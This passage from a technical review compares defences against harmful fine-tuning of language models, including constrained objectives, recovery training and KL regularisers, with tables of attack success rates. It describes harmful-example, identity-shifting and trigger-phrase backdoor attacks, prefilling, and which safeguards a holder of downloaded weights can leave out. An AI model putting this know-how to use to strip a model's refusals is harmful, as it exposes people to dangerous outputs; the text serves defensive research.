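|---|---|---|---|
| Fallen to a tenth | 1.11 | 1.52 | 1.98 |
| Unchanged | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Risen 10 times | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Risen 100 times | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.0002 |
| Risen 1,000 times | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.000002 |

The weight depends on the relative change in a token's probability. With βₜ at 2, a harmful opening token that starts at a probability of 0.0001 loses 98% of its training signal by the time it reaches 0.001. A token that starts at 0.5 can at most double in probability, so its weight never falls below 0.4. The model can therefore still learn to favour tokens that were already plausible, but it's much harder to make an improbable token likely.

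The factor 2/βₜ makes the weight 1 at the start, when the two models are identical. This keeps the gradient the same size as in ordinary fine-tuning, but the constraint therefore has no effect on the first step.

The weight is also never negative, so the constraint can slow a harmful change but not reverse it. A penalty on the KL divergence from the aligned model could lower a token's probability after it had risen too far, whereas this loss only raises it more slowly.

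Qi and colleagues prove that, in the limit of large βₜ, the loss reaches its minimum only when the model matches the aligned model exactly. They assume that every token in the vocabulary has some chance of following each context in the data. But a real dataset usually contains only one next token for each context, so any model that gives that token at least its original probability reaches the minimum, however it distributes probability among the other tokens.

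### A derivation from reinforcement learning

Qi and colleagues also derive the loss from a reinforcement learning problem, in which each token is an action. The model tries to choose tokens that lead to a high reward, with a penalty of βₜ times its KL divergence from the aligned model at position t. Let V(z) be the expected reward after choosing token z. The best model for this problem is

π*(z) = π_aligned(z) · exp(V(z)/βₜ) / Z

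where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives the value of a token in terms of the two models:

V(z) = βₜ · ln( π*(z) / π_aligned(z) ) + βₜ · ln Z

Fine-tuning data contain no rewards, so the derivation assumes that the token in the training answer is usually better than what the aligned model would have written. It sets the probability of this at σ(V(yₜ) − V̄), where V̄ is the average value of a token drawn from the aligned model. Substituting the expression for V cancels Z and leaves

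σ( βₜ · ln( π*(yₜ) / π_aligned(yₜ) ) + βₜ · KL(π_aligned ‖ π*) )

A KL divergence is never negative, so leaving it out gives a lower bound on this probability. Replacing π* with the model in training turns the bound into the σ term of the loss. (The published derivation has the two models in the opposite order inside the divergence, but the bound holds either way.)

This explains why a larger βₜ should keep the model closer to its starting point. But the step that simplifies the loss also drops its only KL term, so the derivation doesn't guarantee that the trained model stays close.

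### Results on two models

In the main experiments, βₜ is 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 from then on. Qi and colleagues don't explain why the first token has a lower value than the next four. The lower value may let the model learn tasks whose answers start without its usual friendly opening. The learning rate rises linearly over the first ten steps, a common technique called warm-up.

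The tests used three fine-tuning attacks from the 2023 study that introduced HEx-PHI, and three harmless tasks. The first attack uses the 100 harmful examples. The second, identity shifting, uses 100 examples of the kind that Leong and colleagues studied. The third, a backdoor attack, mixes 100 refusals with 100 harmful answers to requests that contain a trigger phrase, so that the model appears safe until someone uses the phrase. The harmless tasks are Samsum, SQL Create Context and the GSM8K maths problems. The table gives the ASR before fine-tuning, after ordinary fine-tuning and after constrained fine-tuning.

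| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2-7B: before | Ordinary | Constrained | Gemma-1.1-7B: before | Ordinary | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 1.5% | 88.9% | 4.6% | 1.8% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Identity shifting | 0% | 79.5% | 8.1% | 0% | 83.6% | 9.1% |
| Backdoor, no trigger | 1.5% | 7.6% | 1.9% | 1.8% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Backdoor, with trigger | 1.7% | 90.9% | 10.9% | 1.8% | 82.3% | 1.9% |
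| Samsum | 1.5% | 23.4% | 3.2% | 1.8% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| SQL Create Context | 1.5% | 15.4% | 3.2% | 1.8% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| GSM8K | 1.5% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 1.8% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

The constraint greatly reduced the success of all three attacks on both models. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless tasks raised Gemma's ASR by at most 1.1 points, so there was little increase for the constraint to prevent. The increase may have been small partly because Qi and colleagues used a learning rate for Gemma that was a quarter of Llama's.

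These tests use plain requests, with the trigger phrase added for the backdoor. They don't include prefilling attacks on the constrained models. Because the objective constrains later tokens only weakly, a model could keep its opening refusal and still become more willing to continue a harmful answer that someone else has started.

The next table shows how well the models learned the tasks. For GSM8K the score is accuracy, and for the other two it is ROUGE-1, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer.

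| Task | Llama-2-7B: before | Ordinary | Constrained | Gemma-1.1-7B: before | Ordinary | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsum | 25.5 | 51.7 | 50.1 | 36.0 | 51.5 | 51.9 |
| SQL Create Context | 14.9 | 99.1 | 98.5 | 88.0 | 99.2 | 98.6 |
| GSM8K | 25.5 | 41.7 | 37.4 | 28.5 | 63.3 | 63.6 |

Qi and colleagues call the scores comparable, which is fair for five of the six comparisons. On GSM8K, however, Llama scored 37.4% after constrained fine-tuning and 41.7% after ordinary fine-tuning, so the constraint removed about a quarter of the improvement. Repeated runs varied by less than half a point, so chance probably doesn't explain the gap. A company that fine-tunes a model for mathematics might not accept this loss, especially as ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K raised the ASR by only 1.8 points.

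The constrained objective requires little extra computation. The aligned model's probabilities stay fixed, so the software can calculate them in one pass before training and store one number per token. Training on the three harmless tasks took 5% to 7% longer.

Qi and colleagues also tested Vaccine, an earlier defence meant to make a model more robust before anyone fine-tunes it. It barely helped, and ASRs were 87.3% after training on harmful examples and 78.2% after identity shifting.

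### Does the constraint need to focus on the opening?

Qi and colleagues repeated the Llama experiments with the same βₜ at every position to test whether the first five tokens need special treatment. The first three rows give ASRs, and the last three give task scores.

| | Stronger at the opening | 0.1 everywhere | 0.5 everywhere | 2 everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, ASR | 4.6% | 86.2% | 7.2% | 0.5% |
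| Identity shifting, ASR | 8.1% | 41.6% | 17.1% | 3.4% |
| Backdoor with trigger, ASR | 10.9% | 74.4% | 24.3% | 1.4% |
| Samsum score | 50.1 | 51.7 | 49.8 | 42.5 |
| SQL score | 98.5 | 99.1 | 98.6 | 92.6 |
| GSM8K score | 37.4 | 39.4 | 34.8 | 2.1 |

A weak constraint on every token fails against attacks, while a strong one on every token makes the model much less useful. The first two columns differ only in the strength of the constraint on the first five tokens, so they give good evidence that the opening matters. Strengthening the constraint there cut the attack success rate after training on harmful examples from 86.2% to 4.6%.

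Focusing the constraint on the opening tokens has a smaller advantage over applying a moderate constraint at every position. With βₜ at 0.5 throughout, the ASR after harmful examples was only 2.6 points higher, and the Samsum and SQL scores were almost the same. The version focused on the opening scored 2.6 points higher on GSM8K and roughly halved the ASR for the other two attacks. Qi and colleagues don't report testing the strong constraint only on later tokens, or on more or fewer than five tokens, so the best range of positions is unknown.

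Even the weak constraint, with βₜ set to 0.1 at every token position, lowered GSM8K accuracy by 2.3 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Strengthening the constraint on the opening tokens lowered it by another 2.0 points.

When βₜ was 2 at every token position, accuracy fell to 2.1%, below the 25.5% the model scored before fine-tuning. A model that stayed close to its starting point would have kept most of that accuracy, so a large βₜ evidently doesn't hold the whole model in place. Training may have moved the model only partway from its own style of working to the dataset's, leaving a poor mixture of the two.

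### How much comes from the warm-up?

In the main results, only the constrained runs used warm-up. Qi and colleagues separated the effects of warm-up and the constraint in another set of runs on Llama. All the figures are attack success rates (ASRs).

| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary | Ordinary with warm-up | Constrained | Constrained with warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
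| Identity shifting | 79.5% | 44.8% | 69.6% | 8.1% |
| Backdoor, with trigger | 90.9% | 80.5% | 9.7% | 10.9% |
| Samsum | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
| SQL Create Context | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| GSM8K | 3.3% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 2.0% |

On Samsum, warm-up alone lowered the ASR from 23.4% to 3.8%, and adding the constraint lowered it only slightly further, to 3.2%. The constraint without warm-up had almost no effect. On SQL Create Context, either one was enough by itself. Warm-up also left the task scores almost unchanged, including 41.6% on GSM8K. For harmless fine-tuning on these datasets, warm-up alone seems the better choice, since it gives nearly the same safety without the loss in mathematics performance.

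This result also supports the explanation for why harmless data damages refusals. If large early updates to the opening tokens cause most of the damage, reducing those updates should help, and it did. (The next section looks at other studies of how training settings affect safety.)

Warm-up does not defend against deliberate attacks. It made no difference when the fine-tuning data were harmful, and after identity shifting the ASR was still 44.8%. The constraint adds protection against these attacks that warm-up can't provide.

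The constraint isn't reliable without warm-up. Identity shifting still had an attack success rate of 69.6% against the constrained model, and harmful examples had a rate of 29.1%. Qi and colleagues point out that the first update is the same as in ordinary fine-tuning, so a full-sized step can break the refusal before the constraint has any effect. The loss can then restore the original opening only where the training data contain it.

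Under the backdoor attack, however, the constrained model was about as safe without warm-up as with it, perhaps because half of the training examples were refusals, which kept reinforcing the usual opening.

### Fine-tuning a model that has learned to recover

Training a model on recovery examples should make its safety depend less on the first tokens. Qi and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning tests on the model they had trained this way. In the table, "original" is Llama-2-7B-Chat, and the constrained runs include warm-up.

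| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary: original | Ordinary: recovery-trained | Constrained: original | Constrained: recovery-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| Identity shifting | 79.5% | 53.9% | 8.1% | 3.0% |
| Backdoor, with trigger | 90.9% | 80.0% | 10.9% | 12.7% |
| Samsum | 23.4% | 2.1% | 3.2% | 1.2% |
| SQL Create Context | 15.4% | 3.8% | 3.2% | 0.9% |
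| GSM8K | 3.3% | 0.9% | 2.0% | 0.3% |

Qi and colleagues claimed in the June 2024 version of their paper that recovery training gives better durability against fine-tuning, but changed this to "slightly better" in the ICLR version. The weaker wording fits the results for deliberate attacks, which still succeeded more than half the time. The improvement was large when the fine-tuning data was harmless. After fine-tuning on Samsum, the recovery-trained model had an attack success rate of 2.1%, compared with 23.4% for the original model, and its task score was slightly higher.

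These tests count harmful answers to plain requests, so a model could have a low ASR and still have lost its ability to recover. Zhang and colleagues' recovery-trained Gemma model lost most of its resistance to prefilling after only 50 steps of harmless fine-tuning.

Combining recovery training with the constrained objective improved results against identity shifting and slightly worsened them against the other two attacks, though those differences are too small to mean much. Recovery training also made the constraint less dependent on warm-up. Without warm-up, the attack success rate for identity shifting was 28.8% against the recovery-trained model and 69.6% against the original. For harmful examples, the rates were 9.4% and 29.1%.

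### A test on a newer model

In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) compared their own defence with the constrained objective as a baseline. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on four tasks, with harmful examples making up 10% of the data. The tasks included classifying sentences by sentiment (SST-2), classifying news stories by topic (AG News) and following general instructions (AlpacaEval). A separate moderation model judged which answers to harmful requests were harmful.

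| Task | Harmful answers: ordinary | Constrained | Task score: ordinary | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 67.8% | 25.9% | 94.6 | 93.1 |
| AG News | 69.7% | 30.1% | 91.0 | 89.4 |
| GSM8K | 71.1% | 20.7% | 82.8 | 88.0 |
| AlpacaEval | 74.2% | 23.7% | 43.9 | 33.6 |

On average, the constraint reduced harmful answers from 70.7% to 25.1%. The other three existing defences in the comparison did far worse, with averages of 52% to 63%, but the constraint's result was still much weaker than its results on Llama-2 and Gemma.

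One possible reason is the length of training. Lu and colleagues made 20 passes through up to 1,000 examples, or about 600 steps in most runs, while Qi and colleagues used about 50 steps for the attack with 100 harmful examples. The constraint slows harmful changes but doesn't reverse them, so more could accumulate over longer training. The studies also used different models, judges and mixtures of data, so the comparison can't confirm that training length is the reason.

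The constraint's effect on usefulness was also inconsistent. It raised the GSM8K score by 5.2 points, although it had lowered that score on Llama-2, and it reduced the AlpacaEval win rate by about 10 points in a test of only 105 questions. Accuracy on SST-2 and AG News fell by less than two points, even though an answer in these tasks can be a single label that falls entirely within the five most constrained tokens.

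*Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out another weakness: because the constraint's strength is fixed by token position, harmful text in the middle of a training answer falls where the constraint is weakest. Later methods, such as the one in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026), choose which tokens to protect by their relevance to safety instead of their position.

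## What have later regularised fine-tuning methods changed?

Later methods set the strength of the constraint according to the token itself or how harmful the training data looks, instead of by position alone. Most bring back the KL divergence that Qi and colleagues' constrained objective had dropped. In studies that compared them with that objective, the later methods usually had lower attack success rates (ASRs). The size of the difference is hard to judge because the constrained objective did well in one of those studies and badly in another.

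### A penalty on every token

The simplest regulariser adds a KL penalty to ordinary fine-tuning. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, write the loss as

loss = (1 − β) · cross-entropy + β · KL penalty

Here β is a weight between 0 and 1, and the penalty is the average divergence between the reference model and the model in training over the tokens of each training answer. If the data contain only one next token y* for a given context, the loss is lowest when

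π(v) = (1 − β) · [v = y*] + β · π_ref(v)

where the bracket is 1 for the training token and 0 for any other. The best compromise is therefore a mixture of the training data and the reference model. Suppose the aligned model opens with "I" 90% of the time and almost never with the harmful opening in the training data:

| Opening token | Aligned model | β = 0.1 | β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I", starting a refusal | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
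| Harmful opening in the data | 0.0001 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Experiments by Goel and colleagues fit this pattern. They fine-tuned two 3-billion-parameter models on 300 harmful examples, using fixed weights. The ASR was above 89% with β at 0.1, but with β at 0.9 it was 9.3% for Qwen2.5-3B and 6.7% for Llama-3.2-3B.

The same formula applies to harmless data. With β at 0.9, a token that is very unlikely under the aligned model can't get a probability much above 0.1, even if the task requires that token.

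Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, measured the benefits and drawbacks of a plain KL penalty. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow set of bad answers makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Each of their four training sets had 5,400 examples, all with subtly harmful answers, such as insecure code or bad medical advice. After ordinary fine-tuning, 4.0% to 26.3% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers to general questions were misaligned. With the penalty, the range was 0.4% to 2.2%. This evaluation didn't test refusals, because it used ordinary questions that a model should answer.

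A drawback of the KL penalty was that it kept the model from learning to solve algebra problems in which the researchers had swapped the meanings of the arithmetic operators. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on these problems from at most 1% to between 30% and 38%, but with the penalty it stayed at 1% or below. The model could still learn some new material with the penalty. On questions in Faroese, which it couldn't answer at all beforehand, accuracy was 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it.

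The complete failure on algebra is surprising because the penalty's weight was only 0.1, against 1 for the cross-entropy. By the reasoning above, the model could still give the new tokens a probability of about 0.9. The penalty may have been stronger in practice, for instance if the software summed it over an answer's tokens but averaged the cross-entropy.

### A penalty on the words of a refusal

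A penalty on fewer tokens might protect refusals and leave the model freer to learn. Bach and Tran (2026), in *Guardrails in Logit Space*, propose safety token regularisation, which acts only on the logits of words that are common in refusals: "I", "cannot" and "can't". The loss is

loss = cross-entropy + λ · (1/n) Σₜ Σₖ (zₜₖ − z′ₜₖ)²

where n is the length of the training text, k runs over the chosen tokens, and zₜₖ and z′ₜₖ are the logits of token k at position t in the model being trained and in the original. The penalty is equally strong at every position.

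They trained with LoRA, a common technique that freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. The table gives ASRs, shown as a range where the result depends on which words they protected.

| Fine-tuning data | Model | Before | Ordinary | Regularised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, harmless | Llama-2-7B | 0.0% | 31.7% | 0.0–0.6% |
| Alpaca, harmless | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% | 14.5% | 1.5% |
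| 100 harmful examples | Llama-2-7B | 0.0% | 62.3% | 0.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | Llama-3-8B | 12.7% | 47.3% | 4.0–13.5% |

In a comparison on Alpaca, the regulariser barely affected how well the model learned the data. The loss on held-out examples was 0.79 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.80 or 0.81 with the regulariser.

It isn't obvious why this works so well, because a token's probability also depends on the logits of all the other tokens. Suppose the only two options are "I", with a logit of 10, and a harmful opening, with a logit of 5. The probability of "I" is then 0.993. If training raises the harmful opening to 12 and leaves "I" at 10, the probability of "I" falls to 0.12, and the penalty is still zero.

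Bach and Tran also found that protecting randomly chosen tokens made the fine-tuned model safer. The model uses the same weights for every token, so the penalty may work partly by keeping the whole model near its starting point.

They chose λ separately for each dataset and generally used larger values for riskier data, but a company that runs a fine-tuning service often won't know how risky a customer's data is.

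### Choosing the tokens by measurement

PACT, the method in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, finds the tokens to protect by comparing an aligned model with its base model. The aligned model answers a set of harmful requests, and the researchers then compute, for every token v in the vocabulary,

d(v) = average of [ π_aligned(v | x, y₍ₜ₋₁₎) − π_base(v | x, y₍ₜ₋₁₎) ]

over all positions in those answers. They keep the 50 tokens with the largest values. For Qwen2.5-7B, the top ten include "I", "cannot" and "assistant", but also "or" and a comma.

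To check that these 50 tokens matter, the researchers changed the tokens' logits while the model answered requests from JailbreakBench. Adding 5 to each logit cut the ASR from 33.5% to 0.5%, while doing the same to 50 random tokens gave an ASR of 35.0%. Completely blocking the original 50 tokens raised the ASR only to 41.5%. The tokens therefore seem to be enough to produce a refusal, but the model can often avoid a harmful answer without them.

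During fine-tuning, PACT compares the two models only on these tokens. The reference distribution gives extra weight to the tokens with the largest differences:

q_ref(v) = π_ref(v) · d(v) / Σ π_ref(u) · d(u)

loss = cross-entropy + λ · average over t of KL( q_ref ‖ q )

The sum runs over the 50 tokens, λ is 3 in the main experiments, and q is the distribution over the same tokens in the model being trained, without the weights d(v).

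Because only the reference side has these weights, the penalty generally isn't zero at the start of training, when the two models are identical. If two tokens are equally probable but one has twice the weight, the target makes that token twice as probable as the other. PACT therefore preserves the aligned model's behaviour but also pushes the model being trained towards the tokens most typical of the aligned model's refusals. This may be why Llama-3.1-8B had an ASR of 0.0% on HarmBench after training with PACT, compared with 9.5% before any fine-tuning. The same push could increase over-refusal, which the reported safety tests can't measure because they contain only harmful requests.

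### When the reference model sees a harmful answer

Any method that penalises a model for differing from a reference model at each token has a problem with harmful training data. To get the reference probabilities at token 20, it gives the reference model the harmful request and the first 19 tokens of the harmful answer, which amounts to a prefilling attack. If the reference model's alignment is shallow, it will often predict a harmful continuation, and the penalty will then do little to stop the model in training from learning to write one.

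PACT therefore uses two sets of reference logits. One comes from the full context, and the other from the answer alone, without the user's request. It mixes them as

z_mix = (1 − c) · z_full + c · z_answer

The researchers expect the answer-only logits to be less affected by harmful context, although the harmful part of the answer is still there.

The mixing weight c depends on how widely each model spreads its probability over the 50 safety tokens. Let I be the share of those tokens needed to cover 90% of their combined probability. A model that is confident about how to refuse needs only a few of them. The weight is

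c = σ( I_trained − I_answer )

where I_trained comes from the model in training and I_answer from the answer-only reference. If the model in training needs 20 of the 50 tokens and the reference needs 5, the difference is 0.4 − 0.1 and c is 0.57. With 50 tokens, c always lies between 0.27 and 0.73 at the start of an answer, so both references always count. After a set number of tokens c decays towards zero, because the researchers expect harmful context to matter most early in an answer. PACT thus protects its tokens at every position but still gives the opening some special treatment.

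In the main experiments, the fine-tuning data combined 500 harmful examples from AdvBench (10% of the total) with 4,500 from an ordinary task. The table gives ASRs and task accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Task and measure | Ordinary | Constrained objective | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, StrongREJECT ASR | 71.3% | 10.9% | 9.3% |
| GSM8K, HarmBench ASR | 94.5% | 80.0% | 29.5% |
| GSM8K, accuracy | 81.7% | 56.0% | 80.9% |
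| SST-2, StrongREJECT ASR | 92.7% | 15.9% | 6.4% |
| SST-2, HarmBench ASR | 95.0% | 45.5% | 20.5% |
| SST-2, accuracy | 95.9% | 92.3% | 92.8% |
| AG News, StrongREJECT ASR | 83.7% | 16.9% | 5.8% |
| AG News, HarmBench ASR | 95.0% | 45.5% | 13.5% |
| AG News, accuracy | 89.9% | 89.3% | 89.1% |

PACT was safer than the constrained objective in all six comparisons. On GSM8K it also avoided a loss of about 25 points in accuracy. PACT's HarmBench rates are still well above the model's 7.0% before fine-tuning. On GSM8K with other models, PACT's StrongREJECT rate was about 1% for two Llama models and 12.1% for Gemma-2-9B.

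The researchers also added the parts of PACT one at a time, on AG News with 10% harmful data:

| Penalty | StrongREJECT ASR | HarmBench ASR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL on the whole vocabulary | 36.7% | 73.0% | 89.3% |
| Only the safety tokens | 25.9% | 69.0% | 88.5% |
| With weights on those tokens | 18.9% | 51.5% | 89.2% |
| With the answer-only reference | 6.7% | 10.5% | 88.7% |
| With decay by position | 5.8% | 13.5% | 89.1% |

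Most of the fall in the HarmBench rate comes from the answer-only reference. With the weighted safety tokens alone, PACT was slightly less safe than the constrained objective, which had rates of 16.9% and 45.5%. Choosing tokens by relevance to safety therefore wasn't enough to beat a constraint based on position. The experiment doesn't include the answer-only reference with a penalty on the whole vocabulary, so it's unclear how much the choice of tokens matters with the better reference.

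### A penalty that rises with the risk

The adaptive regularisation of Goel and colleagues keeps the KL penalty on the whole vocabulary but changes its strength during training. A safety critic gives each batch of training data a risk score s between 0 and 1, and the weight of the penalty is

β = 0.1 + 0.8s

Fine-tuning is almost ordinary on a batch with a score of 0, but on a batch with a score of 1 the model being trained has to stay close to the reference model.

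They tested two critics. The activation-based critic is a linear probe on the reference model's hidden states at the end of the request, before it writes an answer. Their probes separated harmful from harmless requests well, ranking a random harmful request above a random harmless one more than 90% of the time. The judge-based critic asks a language model, gpt-oss-20b, to rate answers from both the reference model and the model in training on a scale from 1 to 5. The score is

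s = (rating − 1) / 4

so a rating of 3 gives a β of 0.5.

In the main test, all of the fine-tuning data was harmful. The researchers trained five models for 20 passes through 300 examples from HEx-PHI and then measured ASRs on HEx-PHI:

| Model | Before | Ordinary | Constrained objective | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.4% | 97.3% | 5.3% | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.3% | 96.9% | 4.3% | 3.7% |
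| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.0% | 96.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 96.9% | 13.7% | 5.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.7% | 96.9% | 14.0% | 9.1% |

Adaptive regularisation kept every model close to its original ASR, but this test doesn't show that adapting the penalty helps. When every example is harmful, a good critic should return a high score every time, so β should stay near 0.9. The fixed β of 0.9 gave almost the same ASRs on the two models tested with it.

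An adaptive penalty should have an advantage with mixed data, because it can relax for harmless batches. Goel and colleagues mixed Alpaca with 1% to 9% harmful examples. ASRs ranged from 1.0% to 9.0% with adaptive regularisation and from 3.3% to 12.0% with the constrained objective. Averaged over all models and mixtures, the win rate on Alpaca prompts was 71% after ordinary fine-tuning, 69% with adaptive regularisation and 68% with the constrained objective. The comparison leaves out a fixed KL penalty, the baseline that would show whether adapting the penalty is worthwhile.

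The two defences' ASRs also differ by exactly 4.00 points in 14 of 15 comparisons for Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. Separate training runs would be very unlikely to produce this pattern, so the figures need an independent check.

### What happens when the critic is wrong

The critic slows learning when it flags a harmless example and weakens the protection when it misses a harmful one. If it scores a harmful example 0.1 instead of 1, β is 0.18 instead of 0.9. Under the mixture formula, the model could then learn to give a harmful token a probability of about 0.82 instead of 0.1.

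Goel and colleagues prove that performance declines gradually as the critic gets worse. Let r be an example's true risk, and let L be the fastest rate at which the balance between safety and usefulness can change with β. With the formula for β above, the average change in that balance is at most

0.8 · L · E|s − r|

The bound offers limited reassurance because it concerns an average over the training examples. If 1% of the data is harmful and the critic misses all of it but scores everything else correctly, the average error is at most 0.01. But a small set of harmful examples can change the weights that the model uses for every request. In the mixed-data tests, ordinary fine-tuning with 1% harmful data led to attack success rates of 70% to 93%.

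The evidence that the critics' errors are small is also indirect. The critics' scores had rank correlations of 0.95 to 0.99 with human ratings, but rank correlation measures only whether the scores are in the right order. A critic that always returned half the true risk would have a perfect rank correlation but would never set β above 0.5.

*Beyond Average Safety* (2026) addresses a similar problem with averages in a different way. It fine-tunes a model under the condition that

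P( safety loss on an example rises by more than τ ) ≤ δ

where the probability is over a set of safety examples, τ is the largest acceptable rise, and δ is the share of examples allowed to exceed it. Large failures on a few examples can't then hide behind small improvements on many others, as long as those few make up more than δ of the set.

The activation-based critic is also limited because it scores only the request, and the training data in an identity-shifting attack need not contain any harmful requests. This may be why adaptive regularisation helped less against that attack, reducing the ASR from 22.8% to 16.0% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 20.7% to 15.8% on Qwen2.5-3B. The emergent misalignment data would be an even harder test for this critic, because it pairs harmless questions with subtly harmful answers.

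A high score can also prevent a model from becoming safer, because the penalty that keeps it close to the reference model also preserves that model's weaknesses. In the backdoor test, half of the training examples were refusals of harmful requests. On prompts without the trigger phrase, ordinary fine-tuning on this data reduced Qwen2.5-7B's ASR from 17.0% to 3.3%, while adaptive regularisation reduced it only to 12.3%.

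### Does harmless data need a special loss?

A simpler explanation for the damage from harmless data is poor training settings. A high learning rate or too many passes through the data could change the model more than the task requires and weaken its refusals. If so, better settings would protect refusals without any constraint, as warm-up largely did on two harmless tasks in Qi and colleagues' tests.

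The later studies also provide some indirect evidence. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 harmless AG News examples, with a learning rate of 0.00003 and three passes through the data. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 83.2% to 90.9%, while the attack success rate on StrongREJECT went from 1.6% to 1.3%, so there was no safety damage to repair. PACT reached a lower accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning did, 88.6%, for almost no gain in safety.

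Goel and colleagues report a learning rate of 0.0001 and 20 passes as their general settings. When they fine-tuned the same model on GSM8K, its ASR on HEx-PHI reached 14.3% and its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 89.2% to 74.1%. Four of their five models got worse at the task they were trained on, which suggests the settings were poor. Both regularisers reduced the loss of accuracy in all four. But the two studies used different tasks, so their contrasting results can't be attributed to the settings alone.

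However, poor training doesn't always damage refusals. Bach and Tran fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on common-sense questions and found that doubling LoRA's rank, and so the number of weights it adds, cut average accuracy from 66.8% to 50.8%, while the ASR stayed at 0.19%. With safety token regularisation, accuracy at the higher rank was 67.5%, so here the regulariser mainly made the training more stable.

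*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) instead attributes the damage to a partial conflict between the weight changes that improve task performance and those that preserve safety. If so, careful settings would reduce the damage but couldn't remove its cause. Both explanations could be right if the conflict determines the direction of the damage and the settings determine how far it goes.

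A customer with harmless data could therefore try better settings first, but a provider that accepts data from strangers needs more than that.

### How much better than constraining the first five tokens?

Only the studies of PACT and adaptive regularisation compare their methods directly with the constrained objective, and they disagree about how good it is. Bach and Tran compare safety token regularisation with other defences but not with the constrained objective, and Kaczér and colleagues measured a different kind of harm. The table gives ASRs for Llama-3.1-8B.

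| Study | Harmful share of data | Test | Ordinary | Constrained objective | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* | 10%, with GSM8K | StrongREJECT | 81.5% | 61.3% | 1.0% |
| *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* | 10%, with GSM8K | HarmBench | 87.0% | 78.5% | 0.0% |
| Goel and colleagues | 100% | HEx-PHI | 96.9% | 4.3% | 3.7% |

The constrained objective did far worse in the study with less harmful data. Lu and colleagues' result, 20.7% on GSM8K with 10% harmful data, falls between those two studies' results. The studies used different judges, test requests and training settings. Warm-up could partly explain the gap, because the constrained objective depends on it and neither of those two studies lists it among its settings.

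Another defence tested in both studies is Lisa, which alternates between safety data and task data during fine-tuning and limits how far the model can drift. On Llama-3.1-8B, its ASR was 1.0% on StrongREJECT after training on AG News with 10% harmful data, but 69.0% on HEx-PHI after training on harmful data alone. The low ASRs for PACT and adaptive regularisation therefore can't be compared across the two studies, and neither study tests the two methods against each other.

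Within each study, the clearest gains come where the fixed constraint is weakest. When the backdoor attack's trigger phrase was present, ASRs on four models were 21% to 46% with the constrained objective and 4% to 18% with adaptive regularisation. A constraint on the opening should help least when harmful text comes later in an answer, after the first five tokens. The PACT researchers tested this case by adding harmful training answers that opened with a fixed refusal. Llama-3.1-8B's HarmBench ASR was 5.5% with PACT, against 95.0% after ordinary fine-tuning, but they didn't run the constrained objective on this data.

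The later methods need more memory than the constrained objective. A KL penalty on the whole vocabulary needs a reference value for every token at every position, while the constrained objective needs one value per position. Goel and colleagues estimate that storing the full-vocabulary values for 300 examples of 2,048 tokens would take about 74 GB. PACT compares only 50 tokens but requires two sets of reference logits. Its training used 34 GB of memory, compared with 22 GB for the constrained objective and 19 GB for ordinary fine-tuning.

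## Do these defences hold against attackers who adapt to them?

Three studies published since 2025 tested defences against fine-tuning with longer, repeated or better-tuned attacks than the defences' developers had used, and most of the defences failed. None of the studies tested recovery training or the constrained objective, so it's uncertain how well those would hold up. Much depends on who controls the model, because an attacker who runs the software can leave some defences out.

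### Who can leave a defence out?

Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can train it without the constrained objective. Hossain and colleagues point out that every defence applied during or after fine-tuning has this problem.

Recovery training happens before release, and its effect stays in the weights. Anyone who downloads the model gets the protection but can also remove much of it with harmful fine-tuning, as the earlier tests showed.

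Open-weight developers can't make up for this with controls outside the model. As *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out, they can't restrict who uses the weights, what users ask or what the model answers.

| Defence | On a provider's own service | With downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery training | Acts on every request unless fine-tuning weakens it | Acts until the user trains it away |
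| Constrained objective | The provider can use it for every fine-tuning job | The user can choose another loss |
| Checks during generation | The provider can run them on every answer | The user can leave them out |
| Limits on prefilling and sampling | The provider can reject the request | The user can ignore them |

### What do commercial services allow?

Anthropic used to recommend prefilling, in which a request includes the start of the model's answer, but now blocks it on its newer Claude models. An older, undated guide, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, presented prefilling as a way to set an answer's format or skip its preamble. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, launched in June 2026, return an error if a request is prefilled, and Claude Haiku 5.5, from October 2026, can do the same.

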